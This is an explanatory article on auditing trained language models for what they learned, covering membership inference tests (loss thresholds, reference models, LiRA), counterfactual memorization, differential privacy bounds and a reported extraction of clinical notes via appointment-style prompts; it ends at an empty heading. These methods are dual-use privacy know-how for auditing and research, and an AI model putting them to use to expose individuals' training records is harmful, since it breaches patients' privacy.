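# When better generalization makes models harder to audit for what they learned

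## What an audit of a trained model asks, and with what access

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Its developer trains it on a large collection of documents, adjusting millions or billions of numerical weights until the network gives high probability to the tokens that actually follow. The result is a file of weights with no index of the training documents. A patient, publisher or regulator who wants to know what the model learned from a particular document has to examine the model or get records from the developer.

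Such an examination is a kind of audit. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) use "audit" to mean a methodical check of an AI system, including its development and behaviour, against criteria set beforehand. AI audits cover many subjects, including hiring bias and dangerous capabilities. The audits discussed here examine what a model learned from its training data.

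### Three questions about one letter

Suppose a hospital writes to a patient's family doctor after her stay. The letter gives her name, date of birth, HIV diagnosis and a list of her drugs, along with several paragraphs that the department puts in every letter. Some years later, a company sells a language model for clinical work, and the patient suspects that its training data included her letter.

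An auditor can ask whether the letter was in the training data. Records in that data are called members, and all others are non-members. A membership test, as the term is used here, is a procedure that judges from the model whether a record is a member. Most of the literature calls this a "membership inference attack" because it is written from an intruder's point of view. Gaucher, Linder and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks*, trace the idea to medical studies, where membership in the group of patients, rather than the healthy controls, revealed that a person had a rare condition. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, brought it to machine learning after observing that models often behave differently on data they were trained on. Their test was right more than 70 percent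 of the time on a set of Texas hospital discharge records.

How much this threatens patients is in dispute. If the company trained only on letters from an HIV clinic, knowing that a patient's letter was in the training data is enough to reveal her diagnosis. But Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats*, reviewed the best-known tests on classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) and judged the threat weak under realistic conditions, partly because the tests make too many mistakes to be reliable about any one person. That is reassuring for a patient who wants to stay hidden, but less so for one who wants to prove that the company used her letter, because she needs the same test to work.

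A separate question is whether the letter's text can be extracted, meaning that someone gets the model to produce it and then confirms that it was in the training data. Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, tested extraction in a setting close to the example. They further trained a nine-billion-parameter model on 378,035 notes from small American family practices. Then they prompted it with what an appointment reminder might show: the patient's name and date of birth, the date of the last visit, the doctor and the practice. The model generated notes in response, and 95.9 percent of them contained at least one run of 30 tokens that matched the patient's real notes word for word. Not all of the matching text was private, since about 36 percent of the tokens were template text, such as stock phrases for a normal examination. The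 researchers had also chosen patients with sensitive diagnoses and left the names in, so their figures show what can happen but don't estimate the usual rate.

The remaining question, and the hardest to pin down, is whether the letter has led the model to know or do something that it will not disclose. "Know" here means only that the network's internal state carries the information. When asked about the patient, the model might reply that it has no information on individuals, while its activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) distinguish her from patients without HIV. Or it might steer her away from a drug because of her diagnosis but give an unrelated reason. Latent knowledge is what a model represents about the world but does not report, in cases where the questioner cannot check. Somebody could still check the letter's contents against the hospital's files, but for many things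 that people would like to ask a model, no such records exist.

### Loss, the generalization gap and memorization

The usual measure of how well a model predicts a text is its loss. For a single token, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. In base two, a probability of 1/2 gives a loss of one bit, and a probability of 1/8 gives a loss of three bits. The loss on the letter is the average over its tokens.

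Training loss is the average loss over the training data, and test loss is the average over documents of the same kind that the model has not seen. The generalization gap is the difference:

generalization gap = test loss − training loss

A model with a large gap has overfitted, meaning it does well on its training data and much worse on new data. One can also measure the gap in accuracy. In *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) trained small language models for 60 passes over a sample of web pages, far more than usual. The models predicted the next token correctly 44 percent of the time on pages from the training set and 28 percent of the time on other pages.

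With a gap like that, an auditor can try a simple membership test, which is to classify a record as a member if its loss falls below some threshold. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) use this test as their baseline in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. But loss also depends on how predictable the record is. A hospital letter made up mostly of standard paragraphs will have a low loss in any model trained on other letters from the same department, whether or not the model was trained on this one.

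Counterfactual memorization deals with this by comparing the model with itself. Zhang and colleagues adapted the definition from earlier work on classifiers. For a record *x*,

mem(*x*) = E[ M(A(S), *x*) ], with *x* in S, − E[ M(A(S′), *x*) ], with *x* not in S′

Here S and S′ are random subsets of the data, A is the training procedure, M is a measure of performance and E is the average over many training runs. Counterfactual memorization is the expected performance on the record after training with it, minus the expected performance after training without it. If models trained on the letter correctly guess 70 percent of its tokens and models trained without it guess 45 percent, its counterfactual memorization is 0.25. For the standard paragraphs alone, the two figures might be 96 and 95 percent, which gives 0.01.

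To estimate counterfactual memorization, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models per dataset, each on a random quarter of the documents, so that roughly 100 models had seen any given document and 300 had not. An old news report in capital letters scored 0.65, while stock-market notices that a website had generated from a template scored under 0.04. Among documents with near-duplicates, those with more copies tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.39), because removing one copy leaves the others in place. A model may therefore be able to reproduce a passage that has almost no counterfactual memorization. Nobody trains a large commercial model hundreds of times, so an auditor usually has to settle for a reference model, a second model trained without the record, to judge how hard the record is in itself.

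Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, showed that for classifiers, average memorization over the training records equals, in expectation, the generalization gap measured in accuracy. A small gap therefore means that average memorization is small, but individual records can still be heavily memorized. If 1,000 of a million letters have a memorization of 0.9 and the rest have zero, the average is 0.0009, or 0.09 percentage points, yet a thousand patients are badly exposed. *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, a 2026 workshop paper on models of electronic health records, warns that aggregate measures may hide leakage that affects only a few people.

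### Why one model can do both

Memorizing some training examples can help a model generalize, though textbooks long treated the two as opposites. Feldman's argument starts from the fact that data have a long tail of rare kinds of example. Suppose only one letter in the training data describes a certain combination of diseases. The training data don't show whether that letter is a freak or the sole example of a kind that will appear again. If the kind does appear again, storing the letter will improve predictions on later patients. If the letter is a freak, storing it gains almost nothing. The procedure that generalizes best therefore stores both sorts of letter. In Feldman's numerical example, with 50,000 kinds of item and 50,000 samples, about 17 percent of the samples are the only one of their kind, and a learner that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the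 best possible.

Other facts are worth storing even though they follow no rule. Most English verbs form the past tense like "jumped", but "went" has to be memorized. In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) analysed a mathematical model in which most training labels follow a hidden rule and a fixed fraction are random. The learner has to apply the rule to new inputs and also recall the random labels it has already seen. With enough spare capacity it can do both, although some of the learners they analysed had to give up a little accuracy on the rule to keep perfect recall. A clinical model could likewise learn the general pattern of discharge letters and still retain one patient's date of birth, which it could not infer from that pattern.

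### What the auditor can see

What an auditor can find out depends on what the company hands over. The main levels of access, applied to the letter, are these:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Replies to prompts of the auditor's choice | Entering the letter's opening and comparing the continuation |
| Token probabilities | The probability of each token as well | Computing the letter's loss and comparing it with a reference model's |
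| Weights and activations | The whole network, including gradients (how the loss responds to each weight) | Looking for traces of the patient inside the network, or training it further |
| Training data and logs | The documents, code and records of the training run | Searching for the letter itself |

Names for these levels vary. With "black-box" access, an auditor sees only the model's outputs. Shokri and colleagues counted probabilities among those outputs, but Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, class them as "grey-box". The difference matters because an auditor cannot directly compute a loss without probabilities. "White-box" access covers the weights, activations and gradients. Casper and colleagues call access to the data and the development records "outside-the-box".

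The first three levels are nested, because anyone with the weights can calculate the probabilities, and anyone with the probabilities can generate text. Access to the training data is separate. With it, an auditor may be able to check in minutes whether the letter was there, provided that the company has handed over the real and complete collection. But the auditor cannot tell from the data alone what the model does because, as Cen and Alur point out, the same data can produce many different models, depending on the network's design and the training settings.

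In practice, outsiders tend to get the least access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that external evaluators of the most advanced models often have only black-box access, sometimes with the model's written reasoning added. People disagree about what access these evaluators should have.

### How to score a test

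A membership test gives each record a score, and the auditor chooses a threshold above which a record counts as a member. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

One common summary, the AUC (area under the curve), covers all thresholds at once. It is the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Carlini and colleagues explain why such averages mislead. Suppose one attack identifies 0.1 percent of people with certainty and flips a coin for everybody else, while another is right 50.05 percent of the time about anyone. Both have the same overall accuracy, but only the first can prove that a particular person was a member. The simple loss test resembles the second. On an image classifier with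 92 percent test accuracy and a gap of 8 points, it was right 60 percent of the time when half the images were members, but it identified no members when the false-positive rate was held at 0.1 percent. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a fixed, very low false-positive rate.

Even that leaves out how rare members are. Suppose an auditor has 1,010 hospital letters, of which 10 were in the training data. A test with a true-positive rate of 80 percent and a false-positive rate of 10 percent flags 8 of the 10 members and 100 of the 1,000 non-members. Out of 108 accusations, 8 are correct. This share is the test's precision, here about 7 percent. Had the auditor tried the same test on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, it would have flagged 800 and 100, for a precision of 89 percent. The general formula, with *p* for the share of members among the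 candidates, is

precision = *p* × TPR / ( *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR )

where TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates. A stricter threshold that caught only 2 of the 10 members and flagged 1 non-member would raise precision from 7 to 67 percent, at the price of missing 8 members. *Towards more accurate and useful data anonymity vulnerability measures* (2024) complains that nearly all published membership studies use equal numbers of members and non-members, which flatters the tests. Jebreel and colleagues ask for a precision of at least 95 percent when one candidate in ten is a member. At a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, a test would have to catch about 17 percent of members to meet that standard.

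A control group matters as much as the choice of measure. Ronaghi and colleagues also checked whether the notes their model wrote disclosed diagnoses, even in different wording from the original, and used AUC to measure how well those notes separated patients with a diagnosis from patients without it. When the prompt contained the details from an appointment reminder, the AUC was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. A model might reach these figures by guessing well from age and sex, so the researchers ran the same prompts for similar patients whose notes the model had never seen. Averaged over six diagnoses, the AUC was 0.22 higher for the patients in the training data. When the prompt contained only public facts such as age and occupation, the difference was zero.

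The comparison with unseen patients makes those results evidence about training data. The loss test and counterfactual memorization also depend on a difference between seen and unseen records. Developers try to make that difference small because customers will use the model on documents it has never seen. What can an audit still detect when the difference shrinks?

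## How good generalization and differential privacy limit membership tests

Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) proved in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* that the advantage of one simple membership test shrinks in direct proportion to the generalization gap. Researchers often cite this result to argue that better generalization protects the people in the training data. If they are right, models that generalize better are also harder to audit. But the theorem covers only that test, and only its average performance over records. Differential privacy, a guarantee about the training procedure, limits how well any membership test can perform on any record.

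### The membership game

Yeom and colleagues measure a test with a game between a trainer and an auditor, whom they call the adversary:

1. The trainer draws *n* records at random from a population and trains a model on them.
2. The trainer tosses a fair coin. On heads, she picks a random record from the training data. On tails, she draws a fresh record from the population.
3. The auditor gets the record and access to the model. He also knows *n* and what the population looks like.
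4. The auditor guesses how the coin fell.

The auditor's advantage is twice his chance of guessing correctly, minus one. Coin-flipping has an advantage of 0 and a perfect test has an advantage of 1. Since the coin is fair, the chance of a correct guess is half of TPR + (1 − FPR), so

advantage = TPR − FPR

Members and fresh records come from the same population, so any advantage the auditor has over guessing must come from the model. In the hospital example, the fair comparison is between the patient's letter and letters of the same kind that the company did not use.

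### A test whose advantage equals the gap

Suppose the loss on a record always lies between 0 and some maximum *B*. The auditor computes the model's loss on the record and answers "non-member" with probability loss/*B*, and "member" otherwise. A record with zero loss always counts as a member, and a record with the maximum loss never does. On average, then, the test flags a share 1 − (training loss)/*B* of members and a share 1 − (test loss)/*B* of non-members. Subtracting one from the other gives

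advantage = (test loss − training loss) / *B* = generalization gap / *B*

For a classifier, one can count a wrong answer as a loss of 1 and a right answer as a loss of 0. *B* is then 1, and the test amounts to flagging every record that the model classifies correctly. The auditor needs only black-box access, without probabilities. Here is how the test does on two classifiers:

| Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Advantage | Correct guesses |
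|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 100% | 80% | 0.20 | 60% |
| 99.5% | 99% | 99.5% | 99% | 0.005 | 50.25% |

The test is almost worthless on the better classifier. It also provides poor evidence on the worse one, because it flags four out of five letters that the company never used. If 100 of 1,000 candidate letters were members, it would flag all 100 along with 720 others, for a precision of 12 percent.

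Yeom and colleagues found a similar pattern for models that predict a number, such as a drug dose, with normally distributed errors. An auditor who knows the typical size of the errors on training data and on new data has an advantage that depends only on the ratio of the two sizes. By the paper's formula, the advantage is 0.32 when errors are twice as large on new data as on training data, and about 0.05 when they are 10 percent larger.

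### The limit that differential privacy sets on every test

Differential privacy compares what a training procedure does with and without one record. Training is partly random, so the same data can lead to many different models. A procedure A satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set M of possible models,

Pr[ A(D) in M ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[ A(D′) in M ] + δ

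A small ε means that one record can hardly change the odds of getting any particular model. The term δ is a small extra allowance, which is zero in the examples below. Developers usually meet the condition by adding calibrated noise during training.

The limit on membership tests takes only a few lines to derive. Take the patient's letter and any test at all, and let M be the set of models on which that test flags the letter. If the company trained with the letter, the chance of ending up in M is the true-positive rate. If it trained without the letter, the chance is the false-positive rate. So

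TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

*That which we call private* (2019) takes this inequality from earlier statistical work and uses it to bound the advantage. The same reasoning applies to the models on which the test does not flag the letter, which gives 1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × (1 − TPR) + δ. Adding the two inequalities and rearranging yields

advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1)

According to *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022), this bound can't be improved in general, because a test reaches it in some cases. Yeom and colleagues had a looser bound, e^ε − 1, which exceeds 1 when ε is above about 0.69 and then rules nothing out. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) aimed to fix this weakness.

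With δ at zero, the limits for two values of ε are as follows:

| Most that any test can achieve | ε = 1 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage | 0.46 | 0.999 |
| Correct guesses when half the candidates are members | 73% | 99.97% |
| True-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% | 0.27% | 99.97% |
| Precision when one candidate in ten is a member | 23% | 99.7% |

At ε = 1, a patient who wants to keep her treatment private has good protection. An intruder who accepts one false alarm per thousand non-members will identify fewer than three members in a thousand. The same limit applies to a patient who wants to prove that the company used her letter. Her expert's test can multiply the odds of membership by at most e^ε, or about 2.7. If one candidate letter in ten was a member, the odds start at 1 to 9. The 95 percent precision that Jebreel and colleagues ask for means odds of 19 to 1, which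 is 171 times higher. No test can raise the odds that much unless ε is at least 5.1, the natural logarithm of 171.

More access to the model does not help her. The set M can depend on anything about the model, including its weights, so the inequality covers white-box tests too. It does not cover the company's files, so an auditor who can search the real training data may find the letter there whatever the value of ε.

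The guarantee also weakens for someone with many records in the data. For *k* records together, the limit on the odds rises from e^ε to e^(*k*ε). With ε = 1, the limit for a publisher looking for ten articles at once is about 22,000. That is high enough to allow proof, though a test that could provide it may not exist. An auditor can also use the limit to check the developer's claimed ε, because any test that beats the limit shows that the claim is false. Researchers plant their own records in the data to run such tests.

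A large ε does not mean that tests will succeed. The bound has to hold even against someone who knows every other record in the training data, and real auditors know much less. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) considers an auditor who has a pool of candidates and knows only that the developer trained on a random half of them. Some procedures limit this auditor to at most two correct guesses in three but do not satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε. The table's second column therefore describes what ε = 8 fails to rule out, and does not predict how well tests will do.

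### Does a smaller gap always mean a weaker audit?

Most models are trained without differential privacy, and for those the gap between training and test accuracy is the usual guide to how well membership tests will work. The best recent evidence for this comes from Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026), in *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*. They trained more than 1,000 image classifiers with the same architecture on similar data and ran the likelihood-ratio test of Carlini and colleagues, which is much stronger than a plain loss threshold. In this test, the auditor trains many reference models, some with the record and some without it, and checks which group's losses the target model's loss resembles more. The true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent rose steadily as the accuracy gap widened.

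The clearest example involves data augmentation, training on randomly altered copies of each image. Without augmentation, a model reached 100 percent accuracy on its training images and 77 percent on new ones, and the membership test identified 19.6 percent of the training images. With all the techniques combined, accuracy was 95 percent on training images and 89 percent on new ones, and the test identified 0.18 percent of the training images, about a hundredth of the earlier rate.

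Still, the number of members the test identified differed by up to a factor of ten between models with the same gap. Some individual results also contradict the trend. The test identified only 4.5 percent of members for a model trained with mirrored images, even though its gap was 26 points, compared with 23 for the model without augmentation. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the randomness of augmentation makes auditing harder because the auditor cannot recreate the exact images used in training.

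A small gap doesn't always mean a good model, either. When Rahmani and colleagues stopped one training run early, the gap fell from 23 to 18 points and the true-positive rate from 18.3 to 0.16 percent, but accuracy on new images also fell, from 77 to 68 percent. "Generalizes better" can mean a smaller gap or fewer errors on new data, and Yeom and colleagues' theorem includes only the gap.

The theorem also doesn't limit other tests, which can use any difference between the loss distributions of members and non-members, not just a difference in their averages. Suppose a model's loss is exactly 0.5 on every member, 0 on half of non-members and 1 on the other half. Both averages are 0.5, so the gap is zero and the test in the theorem has no advantage. But an auditor who flags every record with a loss of 0.5 will never make a mistake.

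*The Connection between Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Privacy of ML Models* (Mahajan, Tople and Sharma, 2021) describes a less artificial case. Two classifiers have the same losses on their training data. Classifier A makes many errors on new data, but where it is right, its losses match those on members. Classifier B makes fewer errors, but its losses on new data are all slightly higher than on members. They are low enough for a correct answer, but the difference is enough to tell new records from members. B therefore has the smaller generalization gap but is much easier to audit.

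Experiments with handwritten digits showed the same pattern. Models trained on digits rotated by 15 to 75 degrees were tested on digits at 0 and 90 degrees. Random-Match did better on the new angles than Invariant Risk Minimization, yet a loss test separated its members from non-members more easily. On chest X-rays from several hospitals, one method had a larger generalization gap than another but was about equally exposed. These results are weaker evidence about membership than they look. Every non-member came from a different angle or hospital, so the test may partly have detected that difference rather than whether the model had trained on the image.

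The experiments of Kim, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Privacy Risks of Sharpness Aware Minimization*, don't have this problem, since members and non-members were random halves of the same dataset. Ordinary training lowers the loss at the model's current weights. Sharpness-aware minimization lowers the highest loss within a small distance of those weights, which steers the model towards regions where small changes in the weights make little difference. Developers use it because it tends to reduce errors on new data. Kim and colleagues read Yeom and colleagues' theorem as an upper bound on threshold tests, and so one would expect the method to reduce exposure too. It did the opposite:

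| Image dataset | Training method | Test accuracy | AUC | True-positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 92.3% | 0.730 | 8.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Sharpness-aware | 93.1% | 0.764 | 12.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 67.7% | 0.926 | 27.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Sharpness-aware | 69.1% | 0.937 | 31.0% |

These figures are for the likelihood-ratio test. Other tests and datasets, including hospital records and eye photographs, gave the same result with a couple of small exceptions.

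Kim and colleagues give two connected reasons why sharpness-aware training makes membership tests more effective. First, models from ordinary training are sometimes extremely confident about images they have never seen, so a test mistakes those images for training data. Sharpness-aware training produces fewer such predictions, which makes non-members easier to identify. The researchers proved that, under some assumptions, a small amount of sharpness-aware training always increases the advantage of a confidence test on linear models that fit their training data perfectly. Second, models trained this way memorized more of the unusual but genuine examples, such as close-ups of tigers or tigers in water. Most of the gain in accuracy came from unusual test images, so the memorization that improved the model also exposed its training data.

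A trainer can also deliberately make a model with a small generalization gap easy to audit. In a method from Yeom and colleagues, the trainer uses each record and a secret key to compute a random-looking input and label, then adds them to the training data. Anyone with the key can later recompute the pair for a given record and check whether the model returns the right label. With ten possible labels and three keys, a record that was not in the training data would pass all three checks by luck about once in a thousand times. Image networks trained this way were almost as accurate as normal ones, and the key-holder could tell which records were in the training data. This works only if the trainer cooperates, and a patient with a complaint cannot count on that.

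### Which records stay detectable

Even without a cooperative trainer, some records have detectable effects on a model that average results hide. In *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models*, Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues (2018) looked for such records in models that were not overfitted, using black-box access that returned class probabilities. They first searched for outliers, expecting a record unlike all others to have a unique effect on the model. For each outlier, they trained reference models without it and checked whether the target model's output fell outside the range those models produced.

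The test targeted 16 images chosen from 20,000 handwritten digits and detected them in about 74 percent of the models, with 93 percent precision. It was weaker on five patients in a cancer dataset, succeeding in only 3.2 percent of models, with 89 percent precision. Even with regularization, a standard way to discourage overfitting, one image remained detectable in 34 percent of models with 100 percent precision.

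They also found a record in a census-type dataset that no direct query could expose. By querying the model on related records, they identified it with 100 percent precision in about 15 percent of models. An auditor who computes only the loss on the letter could miss such evidence.

Sixteen images out of 20,000 is less than a tenth of one percent, and the researchers chose them because they looked promising. A patient comes with one particular letter and cannot swap it for an easier one. For her, the useful question is what makes a record detectable, and Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, answer it exactly for linear regression. With *n* records and *d* features, the expected difference between a record's loss when the model trains without it and its loss when the model trains with it is approximately

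gap for the record ≈ 2*r*²*h* / (*n* − *d*)

Here *r* is how far the record's outcome lies from what the true relationship predicts. The leverage *h* measures how unusual the record's features are, as a squared distance from the centre of the population. A record therefore has a large gap if it is both unusual and hard to predict.

With 10,000 records, 100 features and a noise level of 1, an ordinary record (*h* = 100, *r* = 1) has a gap of about 0.02. A record twice as far from the centre (*h* = 400) with four times the error (*r* = 4) has a gap of about 1.3, 64 times as large. With ten times as much data, both gaps fall to roughly a tenth, but the outlier's gap is still about six times the ordinary record's original gap.

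The power of the test falls more slowly than the gap because the model varies less from one training run to the next as the data grow, which makes smaller shifts easier to detect. According to the formulas, the outlier's shift is about 0.8 standard deviations of that variation with 10,000 records and 0.25 with 100,000, so it shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. The ordinary record's shift falls from 0.1 to 0.03 and is practically invisible in both cases.

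The last layer of a deep network is usually linear, even though the whole network is not. Dorseuil and colleagues applied similar formulas to that layer, which requires white-box access to one trained model but no reference models. They compared the scores with results from the likelihood-ratio test, for which they had trained 200 models. On CIFAR-10, the 5 percent of images with the highest scores included about 63 percent of the 1 percent most exposed under that test, compared with 54 percent when images were ranked by loss alone. The method beat the loss ranking in seven of eight settings. The exception was a language classifier that had learned very little.

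### Why accurate models keep rare records

A developer might hope to train these traces away without making the model worse. Feldman's long-tail argument, which the example of the lone letter introduced, implies that this is often impossible. In Feldman's basic model, the world contains *N* kinds of item, and the learner does not know in advance which are common. Suppose a kind appears exactly once in the training data. Its expected frequency, given that single appearance, is

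τ = E[ α²(1 − α)^(*n*−1) ] / E[ α(1 − α)^(*n*−1) ]

where α is the frequency of a kind picked at random and *n* is the number of samples. Every such item that the learner fails to fit adds τ to its expected error on new data. The figure averages over freaks and kinds that will come back, because the learner cannot tell them apart.

In Feldman's numerical example, τ is about 0.47/*n*. For the rarest kind, forgetting would actually raise the error by only 0.09/*n*. Singletons, the samples that are alone in their kind, make up 17 percent of the data. With ten classes, a learner that guesses on them is wrong nine times out of ten. Multiplying 0.47 by 0.17 and 0.9 gives the loss of 7 percentage points mentioned earlier. This loss depends on many kinds having a frequency near 1/*n*. If every kind were either much more common or much rarer than that, forgetting the singletons would barely raise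 the error.

For a classifier, a record's memorization equals the advantage, on that record, of the membership test that flags every correctly classified record as a member. Average memorization therefore equals the generalization gap, as in Yeom and colleagues' theorem. On a singleton that the model has to memorize, the advantage can be near 1.

Differential privacy also caps memorization. At ε = 1, no record's memorization can exceed 0.46, so the model loses some of the accuracy it would gain by memorizing singletons. In 2017 results that Feldman cites, a house-number classifier was 82.7 percent accurate with differential privacy and 92.8 percent accurate without it. Better techniques can narrow such a gap, but Feldman's theorem implies that part of it will remain on long-tailed data.

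Limiting memorization reduces accuracy most for small groups. Feldman considers a problem with 5,000 kinds and a rule that no record's memorization may exceed 0.5. Under this rule, a group with 50,000 samples loses 1.5 percentage points of accuracy, and an otherwise identical group with 10,000 samples loses 3.5. Patients with uncommon conditions would therefore gain the most privacy from such a rule, but predictions about people like them would also lose the most accuracy.

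Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on real images. They trained 2,000 models on random 70 percent subsets of ImageNet, a large photo collection, and estimated how strongly the models memorized each photo. About 32 percent of the photos had a score of 0.3 or more. Removing those photos lowered test accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, modestly more than the 2.6 points from removing the same number at random. The stronger evidence is the 1,641 pairs they found in which one memorized training photo clearly improved the prediction for one test photo. The pairs involved 1,462 test photos, and 1,298 of those depended on a single training photo, usually one that looked very similar. Memorization mattered much less for handwritten digits, which vary little and have many examples of each class.

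*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, reports evidence for the theory from both language and image tasks, but says it is unclear whether the theoretical setting carries over to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory, proposing that memorizing rare examples also helps a model handle new combinations of them.

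If Feldman is right, a membership test on an accurate model should work best on records that a model could not predict from the rest of the data. In a clinical model with a tiny average generalization gap, a letter about an unusual combination of HIV drugs may remain detectable even when a routine letter from the same department is not. Once the company has fifty letters about the same combination, the model can learn it without any particular one of them, and the patient's letter can become as hard to detect as the routine one.

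## How well membership tests work on language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers, which usually train on each picture many times. A language model has so much training text that it may go through most of it only once, and a single hospital letter is a tiny part of the total. Researchers disagreed for years about whether any test could detect a document after one pass. Controlled experiments now show that one pass leaves a measurable trace, at least in small models, but it is usually too faint to identify an individual document.

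### From a loss threshold to LiRA

Suppose an auditor has token probabilities from the clinical model and wants to test two letters for membership. The model's loss is 1.20 nats per token on a routine letter and 3.00 on a letter describing an unusual case. (A nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) Under a loss threshold, the routine letter will again look more like a member because it is easier to predict.

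Some tests try to correct for difficulty using only the target model. The zlib ratio divides the text's total log-probability by its size after file compression. Min-K% averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens, often the bottom 20 percent, on the theory that text from the training data contains fewer tokens to which the model gives very low probability. Min-K%++ also adjusts each token's log-probability for how predictable that position is to the model.

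A reference model gives a more direct correction. The auditor computes

reference ratio = reference model's loss − target model's loss

The name refers to a ratio because the difference between two log-probabilities is the logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities. If a model trained without either letter has a loss of 1.21 on the routine one and 3.10 on the unusual one, the log-ratios are 0.01 and 0.10, so the auditor should now suspect that the unusual letter was in the training data.

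But 0.10 may be a lot or a little, depending on how much the loss on that letter varies from one training run to the next. Carlini and colleagues' likelihood-ratio test, known as LiRA (short for likelihood-ratio attack), measures this variation for each record:

1. The auditor collects a large pool of text similar to the target's training data and adds the letter.
2. He trains many reference models, each on a random half of the pool, so that about half of them train on the letter.
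3. He computes the letter's loss under every reference model. He fits one bell curve to the losses from models that trained on the letter, and another to the losses from models that did not.
4. He computes the target model's loss on the letter and divides the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second.
5. He flags the letter if the result exceeds a threshold, which he has set on known non-members to give a chosen false-positive rate.

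Suppose the average loss on the letter is 2.90 for models trained with it and 3.00 for models trained without it, and the target model's loss is 2.92. If losses typically vary by 0.05 around each average, the likelihood ratio is about 3.3, which is modest evidence of membership. If they vary by 0.20, the ratio is only 1.08, which is almost no evidence.

LiRA needs token probabilities from the target model but not its weights. Its main drawback is the compute needed to train many reference models.

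### Why the early results disagreed

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, ran several membership tests on Pythia, a family of models whose training data are public. Most of the tests did little better than guessing on most kinds of text. Larger models were marginally easier to test, and removing duplicates from the training data made testing slightly harder. The researchers attributed the weak results to the large amount of training data and to the models having trained on it roughly once.

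Other papers had reported AUCs of around 0.8 for similar tests. According to *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), those evaluations used text from before a model's training cutoff as members and newer text as non-members. The two groups then differ in many ways unrelated to training. If the members were hospital letters from 2019 and the non-members were letters from 2025, a test could do well just by looking for the names of new drugs.

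In 2024, Das, Zhang and Tramèr tested simple "blind" classifiers, which never used the target model. These classifiers beat the best reported membership tests on several published benchmarks, as Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) recount in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore not evidence that a test detects membership.

The near-chance results were also hard to interpret. One pass through the data may leave no usable trace, or the tests may have been too weak to find one. Nobody had yet run LiRA on language models at close to a realistic scale.

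### LiRA on thousands of language models

Hayes and colleagues did so by training more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters (another word for weights). The training text came from C4, a large collection of web pages. Each model trained on a random half of a pool, so members and non-members came from the same source and the comparison was fair. To match common practice, the researchers first used about 20 tokens of text per parameter and a single epoch, meaning one pass through the data. LiRA with 128 reference models gave these results:

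| Model size (parameters) | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

All of these AUCs are better than guessing, but none reaches 0.7. More reference models would hardly have helped. In a separate test on a 140-million-parameter model, doubling the number of reference models trained on each text, from 128 to 256, raised the AUC by just 0.2 percent.

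The table shows no steady trend with model size, and some of the differences in it may not be due to size. Two 140-million-parameter models had AUCs of 0.678 and 0.573 after one epoch, a gap almost as large as some of those in the table. The researchers attribute this gap to random variation and different learning rates (how far each training step moves the weights).

A membership test with a respectable AUC can still give unreliable verdicts on individual documents. Hayes and colleagues trained a 302-million-parameter model 127 times on the same half-million texts, changing only the order. The AUC was about 0.75 each time, but the verdicts on individual texts were much less stable. With the threshold set for 2 percent false positives, about 18 percent of members got verdicts that were statistically indistinguishable from coin flips across the 127 models.

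A patient's expert would have only one of those models to examine. If the test flagged her letter, he could not tell from that result alone whether it would also have flagged the letter if the company had trained the model on the same data in a different order. At the much stricter false positive rate of 0.1 percent, about 15 percent of the correct identifications were still of this kind.

### Model size, data and repetition

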